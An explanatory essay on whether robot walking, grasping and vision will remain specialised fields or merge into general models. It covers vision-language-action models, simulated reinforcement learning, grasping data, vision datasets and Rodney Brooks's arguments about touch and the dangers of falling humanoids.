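# Will robots' walking, grasping and vision develop as separate specialised fields or as one general system?

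## What the question asks

Robots that do physical work among people need to move about (locomotion), handle objects (manipulation) and see (computer vision). For decades, researchers studied these skills in separate fields with separate methods. Since 2023, several laboratories have trained AI models that turn camera images into movements, and by 2026 a few of these models were controlling legs as well as arms. Researchers disagree about where this will lead. The fields might stay separate, one general model might take over all three skills, or engineers might keep building the skills separately and combine them in a single machine.

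A household job shows how these abilities differ and where they overlap. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a demonstration by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind in which a humanoid robot was told to "put the watering can into the green bin in the bottom shelf". Walking to the table and then to the shelves is locomotion. Gripping the can, lifting it and releasing it in the right place is manipulation. The robot needs vision throughout to find the table, tell the can from other objects and pick out the green bin. To reach the low shelf, it must also bend or crouch while holding the can out in front, and it falls over if its legs, trunk and arm don't adjust together. Roboticists call this coordination whole-body control, and it belongs to neither locomotion nor manipulation alone.

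A machine that could do this job and a wide range of other human physical work would be an integrated system, whether it contained one neural network or several. The ambition goes back at least to the early 1970s, when, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts, Waseda University in Tokyo built the humanoid WABOT-1 after years of work on walking mechanisms.

### How a robot acquires a skill

A policy is the learned program that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, write a policy that follows instructions as

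$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t)$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at time $t$ (camera images, the instruction, readings from its own joints) and $A_t$ is a short run of future movements. The policy $\pi$ gives a probability to each such run. Those movements are commands to a particular body, with its own joints, sensors and hands, which roboticists call an embodiment. A policy for two arms on a fixed stand has nothing to send to a humanoid's knees.

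Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning, a person performs the task, usually by steering the robot remotely (teleoperation), and training adjusts the policy to reproduce the recorded movements. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries movements without a demonstration to copy, a scoring rule rewards the ones that work, and training makes those more frequent.

All that trial and error would wear out a real machine, so engineers run much of it in simulation, using a computer model of the robot and its surroundings. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* reports that simulated practice runs at thousands of times the speed of human practice in the physical world. But a skill that worked perfectly in the simulator can fail in the real world because of friction, soft materials or quirks of lighting. Even so, today's fluid humanoid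 walking comes from reinforcement learning in simulation, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026).

Training can start from an existing model. Pretraining is a long first round of training on broad data, and fine-tuning is a shorter later round on data from the specific robot or task. For example, in *CLIFT*, Chen, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) took a model that Google DeepMind had pretrained and fine-tuned it for a humanoid with two hours of teleoperated demonstrations per task.

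A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is pretrained on images and text from the web, then trained to output robot movements. It learns what a watering can looks like from the web, and how to lift one mostly from robot data. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model. World-action models, a newer family, usually start from a video generator instead, and predict the robot's movements together with the changes they will cause in the scene.

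### Three meanings of "specialised"

"Specialised" can describe a research field, a trained model or a commercial machine, and evidence about one of these is of little use in judging the others.

A field is specialised when its researchers use their own methods and tests and don't depend on results from neighbouring fields. By that standard, robotics is still largely specialised. Kadam and Parsa found that vision-language-action models (VLAs) for manipulation, VLAs for navigation (choosing a route and following it) and whole-body control for humanoids "developed largely in parallel". Manipulation models output gripper positions or joint commands, while navigation models output points along a route, and the two are tested on different benchmarks. Kadam and Parsa also describe two recent models that learn both manipulation and navigation, UniVLA and Qwen-VLA, as early signs of unification.

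People usually classify a trained model by its training data. *StarVLA-α* (2026) compares "specialists", each trained on the data for one benchmark, with a "generalist" trained on all the data together. A system's size does not determine whether it is specialised or general. Gradient Flow's *Foundation Models in Robotics* describes DeepFleet, which Amazon built to forecast and optimise the movements of more than a million warehouse robots. It has improved the fleet's efficiency by 10% but cannot pick up objects.

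Finally, a machine is specialised when its owner gives it one job. Scientific American explains that engineers design many current robots for clearly defined spaces and a single task. For example, Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit carries warehouse totes, and Figure AI's robots work on assembly lines. A robot can therefore have a human shape without being general, and an observer can learn little about its software from the fact that its job is narrow.

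The fields can merge even if individual robots remain specialised. Chen and colleagues started with a general vision-language-action (VLA) model and narrowed it to three tasks through further practice and fine-tuning. The robot learned to pack a box, insert a bottle into a cup carrier and pass a plate from one hand to the other. They call it a "humanoid specialist", and it succeeded close to 100% of the time. A factory that bought such a robot would have a single-purpose machine, even though its abilities came from general training.

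The reverse also happens in the same robot, which walks and grasps by combining two distinct traditions of robot learning. The VLA in that experiment sets targets for the joints of the arms and hands, but for the legs it gives only a walking velocity and a direction to face. A separate controller, trained by reinforcement learning, works out the commands that move the joints and keep the robot upright.

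### General compared with what?

"Generalist" is just as slippery, because it only means something beside a narrower alternative. Four levels cover most of the systems in dispute.

At level one, a policy has one skill. Examples are walking controllers and policies trained with ACT, a 2023 method that learned fine two-handed tasks from 50 demonstrations each. At level two, one model has many manipulation skills. The company Physical Intelligence trained its VLA π0 on about 10,000 hours of data from seven robot set-ups, and a successor, π0.5, cleaned homes that were not in its training data.

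Level three covers the whole body. *HuGe* (2026) notes that VLAs and world-action models advanced rapidly on arms with a fixed base, and applies three existing VLA designs, unmodified, to controlling an entire humanoid. Google DeepMind moved to whole-body control in July 2026 with Gemini Robotics 2, the model behind the watering-can demonstration. The company's earlier models had controlled only a humanoid's upper body. It has since released a newer VLA, which Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as its most capable.

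Level four is a general AI model, the kind people use for writing, programming and research, that can also control a robot. Two such models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, appeared in the autumn of 2026. According to Kadam and Parsa, the models control robot arms by planning the task and then writing and running control code, whereas a VLA outputs the movements directly.

A VLA is therefore a generalist compared with a single-skill policy but a specialist compared with Gemini 4. Much of the argument about whether "generalists" are winning comes from people making different comparisons. The levels also rank breadth of purpose rather than physical skill. The Gemini 4 models can do many things that no VLA can, but a level-three VLA controls legs, while the robots that Kadam and Parsa report for Gemini 4 are arms.

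### The argument for specialisation

The case that specialisation stands in the way of an integrated system rests on four premises.

1. Each skill advances by its own method.
2. Each skill needs a large amount of data of its own.
3. The data do not carry over: training on one skill does little for another.
4. Buyers pay for single skills.

Reinforcement learning in simulation transformed walking, while manipulation has relied mostly on human demonstrations. Language models could draw on data from the internet, but as Gradient Flow points out, roboticists had no comparable store of physical experience. Someone has to produce that data by steering robots, building simulators or filming people at work.

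The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Roboticists use "transfer" to mean an improvement on one task or body that comes from training on another. If transfer between skills were strong, every hour of grasping data would also help a robot to walk, or at least to carry things while walking, and companies that gathered data for narrow products would be building towards the general system whether they meant to or not. Premise 2 would still be true, but it wouldn't keep the skills separate. Parada writes that moving learned skills from one robot body to another "remains incredibly difficult", but that is the wrong evidence for premise 3, which concerns transfer between skills. A robot could have trouble with either kind of transfer and not the other.

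Premise 4 is about machines, whereas the other three are about fields and models. To connect them, the argument has to assume that the cheapest way to make a single-purpose machine is with a single-purpose model. People rarely state this assumption, and it may be false. A buyer who wants totes moved has no reason to care whether the software could also fold laundry. Gradient Flow likens the old practice of building each robot application from scratch to designing a new car for every trip. If one pretrained model can serve a hundred narrow products after a little fine-tuning, demand for those products pays for the general model.

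Brooks made part of this argument in 1991, when he complained that AI researchers had made "a retreat into specialized subproblems" while hoping that the pieces would one day fit together. A later article, *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, quotes the passage. Brooks thought human-level intelligence was then "too complex and little understood to be correctly decomposed". This goes further than premise 1. Separate methods might only make integration laborious, but if researchers have divided the problem wrongly, the finished parts may not fit together at all. The passage does not mention training data or buyers, so premises 2 to 4 do not come from it.

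Brooks's remedy was to build complete mobile robots from the start and make them the foundation of AI research. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient for that purpose, and proposes software environments such as operating systems and databases, where experiments cost less. General AI models have mostly developed the second way, from text, images and software, and were applied to robot arms only later. Level four in effect tests whether intelligence that developed without a body can later control one.

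### Less likely, or only later

If all four premises are true, two different conclusions might follow. Specialisation might make an integrated system less likely ever to exist, or the system might still come, but later than if researchers had worked on the whole problem together.

The claim that an integrated system will come later and the claim that it is less likely to come at all are hard to tell apart when a forecast has a deadline. Someone who expects the system in 2050 and someone who expects it never will both give low odds for 2035. Without the deadline, they disagree completely. The two claims also need different evidence. For "later", it is enough that separate methods and data take time and money, since each skill that engineers finish stays finished and the remaining work shrinks. "Less likely" needs an obstacle that remains when every separate skill is mature. Buyers might be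 so content with single-purpose machines that nobody ever pays to combine them, or the parts might not fit together, as Brooks feared. A long enough delay could also become permanent if investors gave up and the work stopped, but that is a further claim about investors, and the four premises don't contain it.

Most of the public disagreement is about dates. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, told journalists that the problem of general-purpose humanoids would be solved within a few years. Six months later Brooks predicted that the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity were more than ten years away. Scientific American reports both forecasts. Brooks also treats human-level intelligence as a whole as distant but achievable, and has leaned towards it taking "a hundred years, or more" of concerted effort.

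Even some fierce critics of present methods do not say that a general system is impossible. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, told Quanta Magazine that the vision-language-action (VLA) approach is "doomed to fail", but wants to replace it with models that can learn force and acceleration at a basic level. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, favours large-scale data collection and large pretrained models, and says that it will take time.

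There are three main positions on how walking, grasping and vision will develop. People who expect lasting specialisation think the skills will keep needing their own methods, data and products, and that a machine with all of them will remain rare or never arrive. Supporters of one general model think training across skills and bodies will eventually beat training on each alone, so that a single model absorbs the separate fields. Supporters of separate parts think engineers will keep building specialised components, because those work best, and will join them in one machine. They can fully accept the first three premises and still expect the integrated system.

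## How robots learn to walk, grasp and see

All three fields now rely on neural networks, often similar ones. The fields differ most in where their training data comes from. Walking uses data from simulators, grasping uses data mainly from real robots and people, and vision uses the billions of photographs that people were already taking for other reasons.

### Walking: practice in simulation

Engineers used to need elaborate hand-built models of a legged robot's dynamics to get it across rough ground. Learned controllers came later, but took 12 to 120 hours to train. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) cut the training time for a four-legged robot called ANYmal to under 20 minutes on a single graphics processor (GPU).

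Their policy runs 50 times a second. Each time, it reads the robot's joint angles and speeds, the tilt and velocity of the body, its own previous command, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. It returns a target angle for every joint, and a simple motor controller drives each joint towards its target.

In training, the simulator ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once. Each copy acted for 24 time steps, about half a second, and the algorithm then increased the probability of movements that had earned more reward than expected. Repeating this 1,500 times produced about 147 million time steps, or 34 days of simulated walking. The terrain's difficulty depended on each robot's progress. A robot that walked off its patch of terrain started next time on a harder one, and a robot that covered too little ground went back a level. Stair heights increased with difficulty, from 5 to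 20 centimetres.

The scoring rule does most of the teaching. A simplified version has three parts:

$$r_t = w_v \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert v^*_t - v_t\rVert^2}{0.25}\right) - w_\tau \lVert \tau_t\rVert^2 - w_f F_t$$

Here $v^*_t$ is the commanded velocity and $v_t$ the actual one, in metres per second. The joint torques $\tau_t$ are a proxy for energy use, and $F_t$ is 1 if the robot has fallen and 0 otherwise. The weights $w$ set how much each part counts. A robot told to walk at 1 metre per second that walks at 0.5 gets 37% of the speed reward, and one that stands still gets 2%.

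Rudin and colleagues used nine reward terms. Some cover speed and torque, while others discourage bouncing, jerky commands and knocks to the knees, or encourage longer steps. No term covers falling, but the simulator resets any robot whose body hits the ground, so the robot loses any reward it would have earned afterwards.

A simulator never models friction, weight and motors exactly. Engineers compensate by training the policy in many variations of the simulation, a technique called domain randomisation. Each simulated ANYmal had its own friction coefficient, between 0.5 and 1.25. The team also added noise to the sensor readings and pushed every robot once every 10 seconds, changing its speed by up to 1 metre per second. A policy that works across these variations will probably work on the real robot too, provided real conditions fall within the simulated range. ANYmal's springy motors were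 too complicated to handle with randomisation alone, so the team used a small neural network to imitate them in the simulator.

The finished policy went up and down real stairs with no further training. Its weak point was perception. The real robot's map of the ground, built from laser scans, was poor, so the team had to cap the robot's speed at 0.6 metres per second.

Humanoids caught up a few years later. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 humanoids on one consumer graphics card. They used fewer than ten reward terms, where 20 or more had been common. One term gives the robot a small reward for every time step it stays on its feet.

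#### Why a small network is enough

*SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical humanoid policy as a network of about three layers, trained on a few GPUs for a single task. The network can be that small because it receives so little data. A newer and broader controller, *Holosoma-Tracker* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), still receives only 785 numbers per step, all about the robot's own body and the movement it should make. By comparison, a colour image of 472 by 472 pixels, the size one well-known grasping system used, contains about 670,000 numbers.

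Walking is also unusually easy to simulate. A manufacturer knows the mass and shape of every part of its robot, so the simulator starts with a good model of the robot's body, which matters most. Beyond that, it mainly has to model ground height, friction and occasional shoves. Internet data would add little, because web pages don't contain the torque a knee needs when the foot lands on a loose stone.

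#### From walking to whole-body movement

A drawback of small single-task policies is that every new movement needs a new scoring rule, or reward. A robot rewarded only for walking forwards learns nothing about getting up off the floor. Even the ANYmal training method needed an extra reward term, for standing on one foot, to get a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

Luo and colleagues, at Nvidia, replaced the hand-written rules with motion tracking. Actors perform movements in a motion-capture studio, software converts each recording to the robot's proportions, and the policy earns reward for matching the result frame by frame. *HuMiT* (2026) gives a typical form:

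$$r = w_1 \exp(-E_1/s_1^2) + w_2 \exp(-E_2/s_2^2) + \dots$$

Each $E$ is an error, such as the gap between where a forearm is and where it should be. The matching $s$ sets how much error is tolerable, and $w$ is a weight. The same rule now applies to dancing, crawling and walking. The robot still learns by trial and error under randomised physics, and the human recording only supplies the target.

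SONIC, the resulting controller, was trained on 611 hours of human movement, using 128 GPUs for a week. Its network has 42 million parameters (adjustable numbers), far more than a walking policy needs but far fewer than a language model has. On a real G1 it completed 123 of 124 movements, with one attempt at each. The simulator was least accurate at the feet, where the robot touched the ground. The error there rose from 29 millimetres in simulation to 54 on hardware, while the upper body was about 22 millimetres off target in both.

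SONIC also did better than OpenHomie, a controller built specifically for walking, when both were given speed commands in simulation. It stayed upright in 98.5% of runs, compared with 43% for OpenHomie. Much of that gap comes from commands above 2 metres per second, where OpenHomie mostly fell over, so the result is weaker evidence about performance at ordinary walking pace.

The computing needed for training has since fallen sharply. In *SuperMimic* (2026), Liao, Shao and colleagues trained a network to predict the robot's physics, then used it to calculate directly how each movement should change, instead of estimating this from noisy trials. After three hours on one GPU, their tracker failed on 25 of 129,514 benchmark movements, compared with 179 for SONIC. After 9.8 hours on two GPUs, it failed on none. Cao and colleagues, at Amazon, tried the method on their own tracker and got lower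 errors than with their standard training method on walking, handling and dance movements, using under 1% of the GPU time. The two teams share an author, but they used different trackers and tests.

Individual trackers are beginning to work on many different robot bodies. *MimicAll* (2026) trained one policy for 4,096 simulated variants of 16 humanoid families, and the policy succeeded 93.5% of the time on variants outside the training range.

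A tracker can't make decisions. It follows a movement that a person or another model supplies, and it will walk into a chair that is in the way. Robots in 2026 move very well, but "walking" in this sense leaves out most of what a person does when crossing a room.

### Grasping: three ways to get data

#### Computing it

Nobody has found a way to generate grasping data as easily as simulators generate walking data, though Mahler, Liang and colleagues (2017) came close for a narrow version of the problem in *Dex-Net 2.0*. Their software took 1,500 three-dimensional models of objects, placed each on a virtual table and proposed up to 100 positions for a two-fingered gripper. It then used the geometry and a range of plausible friction values to calculate whether each grip would hold. Adding rendered depth images produced 6.7 million examples, which were used to train a network to predict from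 a depth image how secure a grip would be.

On a real robot, it picked up eight familiar, awkwardly shaped objects 93% of the time. On 40 unfamiliar household objects, 68 of the 69 grips it rated secure held. But the calculation assumes that each object is rigid, has a mass of 1 kilogram and sits alone on a flat surface. It also covers only the choice of grip, whereas pouring, folding and inserting depend on what happens after the fingers close.

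#### Letting robots practise

Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016) had already tried the opposite approach at Google in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*. Over two months, between 6 and 14 robot arms made about 800,000 attempts to pick objects out of bins. The robots automatically assessed each attempt by checking whether the fingers had stopped short of closing and by comparing photographs of the bin before and after letting go.

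The network learned to predict whether a given movement would end in a successful grasp, and the arm chose a new movement two to five times a second. This version, which looked repeatedly, failed on 20% of attempts, against 43% for one that looked once and then carried out a fixed movement. More data also reduced failures. When the robots had to empty a bin, the failure rate over the first 30 attempts was 47.5% with about an eighth of the data, 36.7% with a quarter, 25% with half and 17.5% with all of it.

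Two years later Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, applied full reinforcement learning to 580,000 real attempts by seven robots. The reward was 1 for holding an object at the end and 0 for failing, with a small deduction for each step. The policy succeeded in 96% of attempts to grasp objects it had never encountered, and it learned on its own to nudge objects apart and to try again after a bad grip. Such data takes a long time to replace, however. *Quantile QT-Opt for Risk-Aware Vision-Based Robotic Grasping* (2019) describes repeating the work on a different robot, using 559,642 attempts collected over five months.

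To learn from practice, a robot needs some early successes and a way to recognise them, which is a more basic limitation than cost. In the 2016 experiment, random movements picked something up 10% to 30% of the time, so the robots had successes to learn from on the first day. But random movements will almost never fold a shirt, and a robot can't easily check whether it has folded one well.

#### Having people demonstrate

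Teleoperation avoids both problems, because the person steering the robot already knows how to do the task. A few dozen demonstrations can be enough to teach one skill to a fixed pair of arms, but humanoid tasks take more. Luo and colleagues put a VLA on top of SONIC and gave it 300 demonstrations of walking to a table and moving an apple to a plate. It succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. A longer task, which ended with the robot standing on one foot, pressing the pedal of a bin with the other and throwing in a can, took 1,000 demonstrations and succeeded in 6 of 10 trials.

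According to Cao and colleagues, demonstrations remain the main source of data for tasks that combine walking and handling. Each demonstration occupies a person and a robot throughout, and a single fall can stop recording for hours or damage the machine. Better walking controllers therefore help manipulation partly by letting people collect handling data faster, even if the two skills never share a neural network.

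The largest models now learn from recordings of people as well as robots. Li Yuan (2026) reports in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展* that Generalist's GEN-1, released in April 2026, trained on more than 500,000 hours of physical data and averaged 99% success on several simple tasks, up from its predecessor's 64%. Its successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, without any change to its parameters. The demonstration is too short to teach gripping, so it specifies the task for a model that has already learned to grip, much as a prompt does for a language model.

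Until recently, most robots also needed training data from robots with exactly the same body. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) argues that customers won't buy a robot until it is useful, but it can't become useful until enough of them have bought it and generated data. The company's model, Dream-1, can operate two-armed robots that were not in its training data, as long as they have simple two-fingered grippers.

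### Why contact is hard to simulate

If simulation is so cheap, the natural question is why hands don't learn the way legs do. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) blames poor touch sensors and inaccurate models of the motors, which have kept the method from spreading to manipulation. Friction adds a difficulty of its own. In the standard textbook model, a finger that presses on a surface with force $f_n$ holds the object as long as the sideways force $f_t$ satisfies

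$$|f_t| \leq \mu f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. Above that limit the object slides. Near the limit, a small error in $\mu$ turns a secure grip into a dropped glass.

The same law applies under a robot's foot, but the consequences are milder there than in a hand, where controlling the contact is the task itself. If a foot slips a centimetre, the robot can correct at the next step, and its policy has been trained to recover from shoves much worse than that.

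Real contact is also more complicated than the formula. Simulators often simplify the shapes of objects to save computing time, and *Real-IKEA* (2026) found that this closes up holes and flattens curves. If the gap behind a drawer handle is filled in, a simulated robot can't hook a finger under the handle, so it learns to squeeze it instead, and its grip slips when the drawer is stiff. Simulated touch is simplified too. The method in *TactileLab* (2026) assumes that an object doesn't slide against the fingertip, and simulating that slip remains an open problem.

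Soft objects are harder to handle than rigid ones. Six numbers describe a rigid cup's position and orientation, but a towel can crumple in endless ways. *The Language of Deformation* (2026) points out that a camera shows only part of the towel's state. The material may also respond differently in different places. In simulation, thin cloth tends to pass through itself or the gripper, and a movement that relies on this error is usually impossible on a real robot.

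Engineers are making progress on these problems. *SimWeaver* (2026) switches off the cloth's collisions with itself close to the gripper jaws, makes the simulator untangle the cloth before it leaves that zone, and reports no measurable harm when the skill moves to a real robot. *TDC* (2026) avoids the need to simulate forces accurately. Its policy learns only the direction in which to push, which carries over to the real robot, and an engineer sets the strength by hand. *Closing the Reality Gap* borrows its method from work on legged robots. It simulates touch at scale, measures how the real motors respond to current, and randomises what remains uncertain. It also lists noisy cameras and unfamiliar situations as sources of error, alongside motors and contact, and walking robots have had to deal with all four. The obstacle looks more like a long list of engineering problems than a barrier,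 though slip and cloth may remain unsolved for some time.

### Vision: data that already existed

Computer vision had its data breakthrough well before robotics did. In 2009, academics began publishing ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by hand into categories such as dog breeds and kinds of vehicle. In 2012, a neural network trained on more than a million of these photographs beat every rival method in an annual contest. Alex Krizhevsky, who built that network, was later one of the four researchers behind the 2016 grasping experiment, which used the same general type of network.

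Hand labelling is slow, and researchers have steadily come to rely on it less. In self-supervised learning, the training signal comes from the image itself. A common method is to take two different crops from one photograph and train the network to produce similar representations of them, which it can only do by detecting what the crops have in common. *DINOv3* (2025) used this approach to train a single network that, with no further training, matched or beat the best earlier results on a wide range of visual tasks. *DINOv3-Diffusion Policy* (2025) reports that the training set held 1.7 billion images, and tests the network as the vision component of a robot policy.

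Besides a description of the scene, a robot needs to know where one object ends and the next begins. Drawing these outlines is called segmentation. Meta released its Segment Anything Model (SAM) in 2023 with a dataset of over a billion outlines, nearly all of which the model had drawn itself in the later stages of data collection. Users of SAM and SAM 2 typically clicked on an object or drew a box around it, but with SAM 3 they can enter a phrase instead. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) gives the example "segment all ripe apples", for which the model has to find every ripe apple without further help. People and AI annotators built SAM 3's training data. *SAM 3* (2025) reports double the performance of earlier systems on this kind of request, though the model still has difficulty with terms from unfamiliar domains.

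The internet could supply the training data for vision because online photographs are already the right kind of input. A vision model takes in pixels and returns a statement about them, so it doesn't matter who took the picture or why. Online text is just as usable for language models, and Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, cites an estimate that their training sets have doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A grasping policy has to return motor commands, which rarely accompany the photos and videos people upload. For example, a video of someone opening a jar shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press.

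In practice, vision is no longer fully separate from robotics, because roboticists use vision researchers' models as parts of their own systems. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) routinely contain a ready-made vision network. OpenVLA, for instance, can use DINOv2 to locate objects. Vision researchers still have their own benchmarks and conferences.

### Which differences are fundamental

| | Walking | Grasping | Vision |
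|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | Simulated trial and error; more recently also recorded human movement | Computed grips, real attempts, human demonstrations | Photographs and video, some with labels or outlines |
| Amount | 34 simulated days for one policy (Rudin and colleagues); about 850 hours of human movement (Cao and colleagues) | 6.7 million computed grips (Mahler and colleagues); 580,000 real attempts (Kalashnikov and colleagues); over 500,000 hours for GEN-1 (Li Yuan) | 1.7 billion images (*DINOv3-Diffusion Policy*) |
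| Cost of one more example | About 1.5 seconds of GPU time per simulated hour | Around a minute of robot time per attempt, or a person's time for each demonstration | Almost nothing for a plain photograph; some human checking for a labelled one |
| Feedback signal | A score at every step | Pass or fail at the end, or the demonstrator's own movements | The image itself, or labels from people and models |
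| Control rate | 50 commands a second | One plan per grasp (Mahler and colleagues); 2 to 5 commands a second (Levine and colleagues) | None, since the output is not a movement |

The gap in control rate exists because a standing robot has to keep its balance. An upright body whose centre of mass is a metre off the ground topples like an upside-down pendulum, so a small lean grows by about 6% in a fiftieth of a second and almost fivefold in half a second. An arm bolted to a table can safely wait half a second for its next command, but a humanoid that waited that long would often fall. Any machine that handles objects while standing on two legs therefore needs a fast control loop, though physics doesn't determine whether that loop has to be a separate network.

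Walking and grasping will also continue to differ in how much a designer can know in advance. A company has drawings of its own robot but not of the contents of a stranger's kitchen, and a robot can't see how much a closed carton weighs before lifting it. Better simulators can give a policy more varied practice, but they can't supply the weight of a particular carton, so hands will still need touch and broad experience in a way that legs on a firm floor do not.

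Most of the other contrasts are habits, such as training legs by trial and error and hands by imitation. QT-Opt used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, for grasping in 2018, and the best humanoid controllers now copy human movement. Network size doesn't divide the fields either, since QT-Opt had about 1.2 million parameters, the same as the smallest version of SONIC. It was fair to say in 2021 that each skill advanced by its own method, but that description is much less accurate now. The claim that each skill needs a large supply of its own hard-to-collect data has held up better, but mainly for hands, since simulated steps and photographs are both easy to obtain.

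## The case for lasting specialisation

Rodney Brooks, who began building humanoids in 1992, makes the most detailed argument against the general-purpose robot. His companies have sold Roomba vacuum cleaners and thousands of two-armed factory robots. His current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled robots for warehouses, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

### The argument from touch

Brooks's September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* starts with the plan he thinks most humanoid companies are following, which is to film people at work and train a network on the video. End-to-end learning, in which a network learns the whole path from input to desired output, had transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and the companies hoped it would do the same for robot hands. Figure AI announced that it would teach its robots from first-person video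 of everyday tasks. Tesla recorded workers folding T-shirts while wearing helmets and backpacks fitted with five cameras.

Brooks argues that the three earlier successes were less end-to-end than they look, because engineers had first put the input into a helpful form. Speech recognisers typically received a signal that software had already cut into slices of about 25 milliseconds and split into frequency bands. Image labelling used convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors everywhere in a picture, so they detect a cat in the corner the same way as a cat in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima drew on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys when he devised an early version in the 1970s. Language models receive text as tokens, which are words or common parts of words, and turn each token into a long list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3). Words that people use in similar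 ways get similar lists.

These "front ends" grew out of older technologies for transmitting and storing human signals. Telephone engineers, for example, had worked out which parts of a voice a listener needs to understand it. Touch has no such history, and there is no standard way to record what a fingertip feels and play it back to another hand.

Brooks then argues that dexterity depends on touch. He describes two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles repeatedly, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes four times as long. The hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 mechanoreceptors, nerve endings that respond to pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings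 in the fingers detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. They let a person hold a glass just tightly enough without knowing its friction coefficient, which is hard to get right in simulation.

A film of the woman's hand would record none of these sensations, so Brooks concludes that more film won't supply them. He also doubts that robots should be learning policies, which go straight from what the robot senses now to its next movement, because people often seem to follow a plan (find the match, turn it round, strike it) and use touch to adjust each step.

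Benjie Holson, a colleague whom Brooks quotes, explains why demonstrations can still look impressive. Folding a towel takes little force and no separate finger movements, and it tolerates errors of 1 to 3 centimetres. Holson proposes harder tests for humanoids, which include hanging up a dress shirt that starts with a sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand.

### Can robots manage with less touch?

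The claim about front ends is the weakest step in the argument. Many current vision models, including the main DINOv3 network, are transformers that cut an image into small squares and learn most of the rest, without the built-in pattern-matching of a convolutional network. Wav2vec 2.0, a speech model that Facebook released in 2020, learned from the raw sound wave. With enough recorded data, a network can evidently learn much of the front end. Engineers may therefore be able to train a network on touch before they understand how touch works, though they still have to collect the recordings.

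The match films can also be read another way. In a comment under the essay, a manipulation researcher who signed as Oliver pointed out that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. Oliver's group has built robot hands from materials that yield on contact, and these can handle objects for long periods with no sensing at all. Oliver still expects dexterity to need sensing eventually, and agrees with Brooks about humanoids. QT-Opt also showed how much simple grasping can achieve with camera images.

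Another reader raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that living independently is not the same as doing factory work or nursing at normal speed, which humanoid companies promise their robots will do. He gave the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag and picking out the right object by feel. A camera on the robot's head would not help with this task.

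The strongest objection to Brooks's argument comes from language models. For years, sceptics said that a machine could not master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks admits that he and most other researchers were surprised when language models did. Enough video might make up for missing touch in the same way. However, online text gives language models examples of what they have to produce, which video of hands does not do for robots. Robots also have far less suitable data, and the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg wants to close that gap partly with conventional engineering.

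Companies have started to add the missing sensors. Weeks after the essay appeared, Figure AI announced a robot called Figure 03, with a camera in each palm and fingertip sensors that, according to the company, can detect a force of 3 grams. The palm camera can still see an object when the hand blocks the view from the head, for instance inside a cupboard. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed alongside. The wearer's fingers drive the robot's fingers and feel resistance at the joints, while touch sensors on the robot hand record each contact. These devices are far less sensitive than a human hand, but nobody knows how much of that sensitivity a robot needs.

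Robot hands are also becoming more agile. *Severed robot hand looks like a futuristic Thing from ‘The Addams Family’* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a detached hand that can type on a keyboard and play a video game. Brooks usually objects that a hand that does one task well on film does not generalise much beyond it. *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) adds that viewers can't tell whether they are watching the one success in 100 attempts.

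When readers suggested other sensors, Brooks said he had nothing against them and was arguing only that ordinary video would not be enough. The argument from touch therefore holds only until someone records touch in quantity. It also supports the claim that grasping is difficult, but not that grasping must remain a separate field, because engineers could feed touch data into a general model as easily as into a specialised one.

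### Falling robots and the shape of the body

Brooks's other main argument concerns walking, the skill that looks closest to finished. Humanoids keep their balance with powerful motors that move the limbs hard when the robot starts to tip. If the correction fails, the metal limbs are still moving fast as the robot goes down. Size makes this much worse. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by $2^3 = 8$, and Brooks estimates that the energy involved rises at least as much. For a simple topple the increase is even steeper, because the energy released is

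$$E = mgh$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ is the strength of gravity and $h$, the height of the centre of mass, doubles too. A full-size humanoid therefore hits the ground with about 16 times the energy of a half-size one. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size humanoid that is walking.

A reader asked why a falling robot couldn't cut power to its motors. Brooks answered that its limbs would keep moving at the speed they already had. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) adds that the red emergency-stop button used on industrial robots may make a balancing robot fall, because it cuts the power. Many manufacturers are now making lighter humanoids, but these can't carry much or support an elderly person getting out of bed. This matters because home care is one of the main arguments for giving a robot a human shape.

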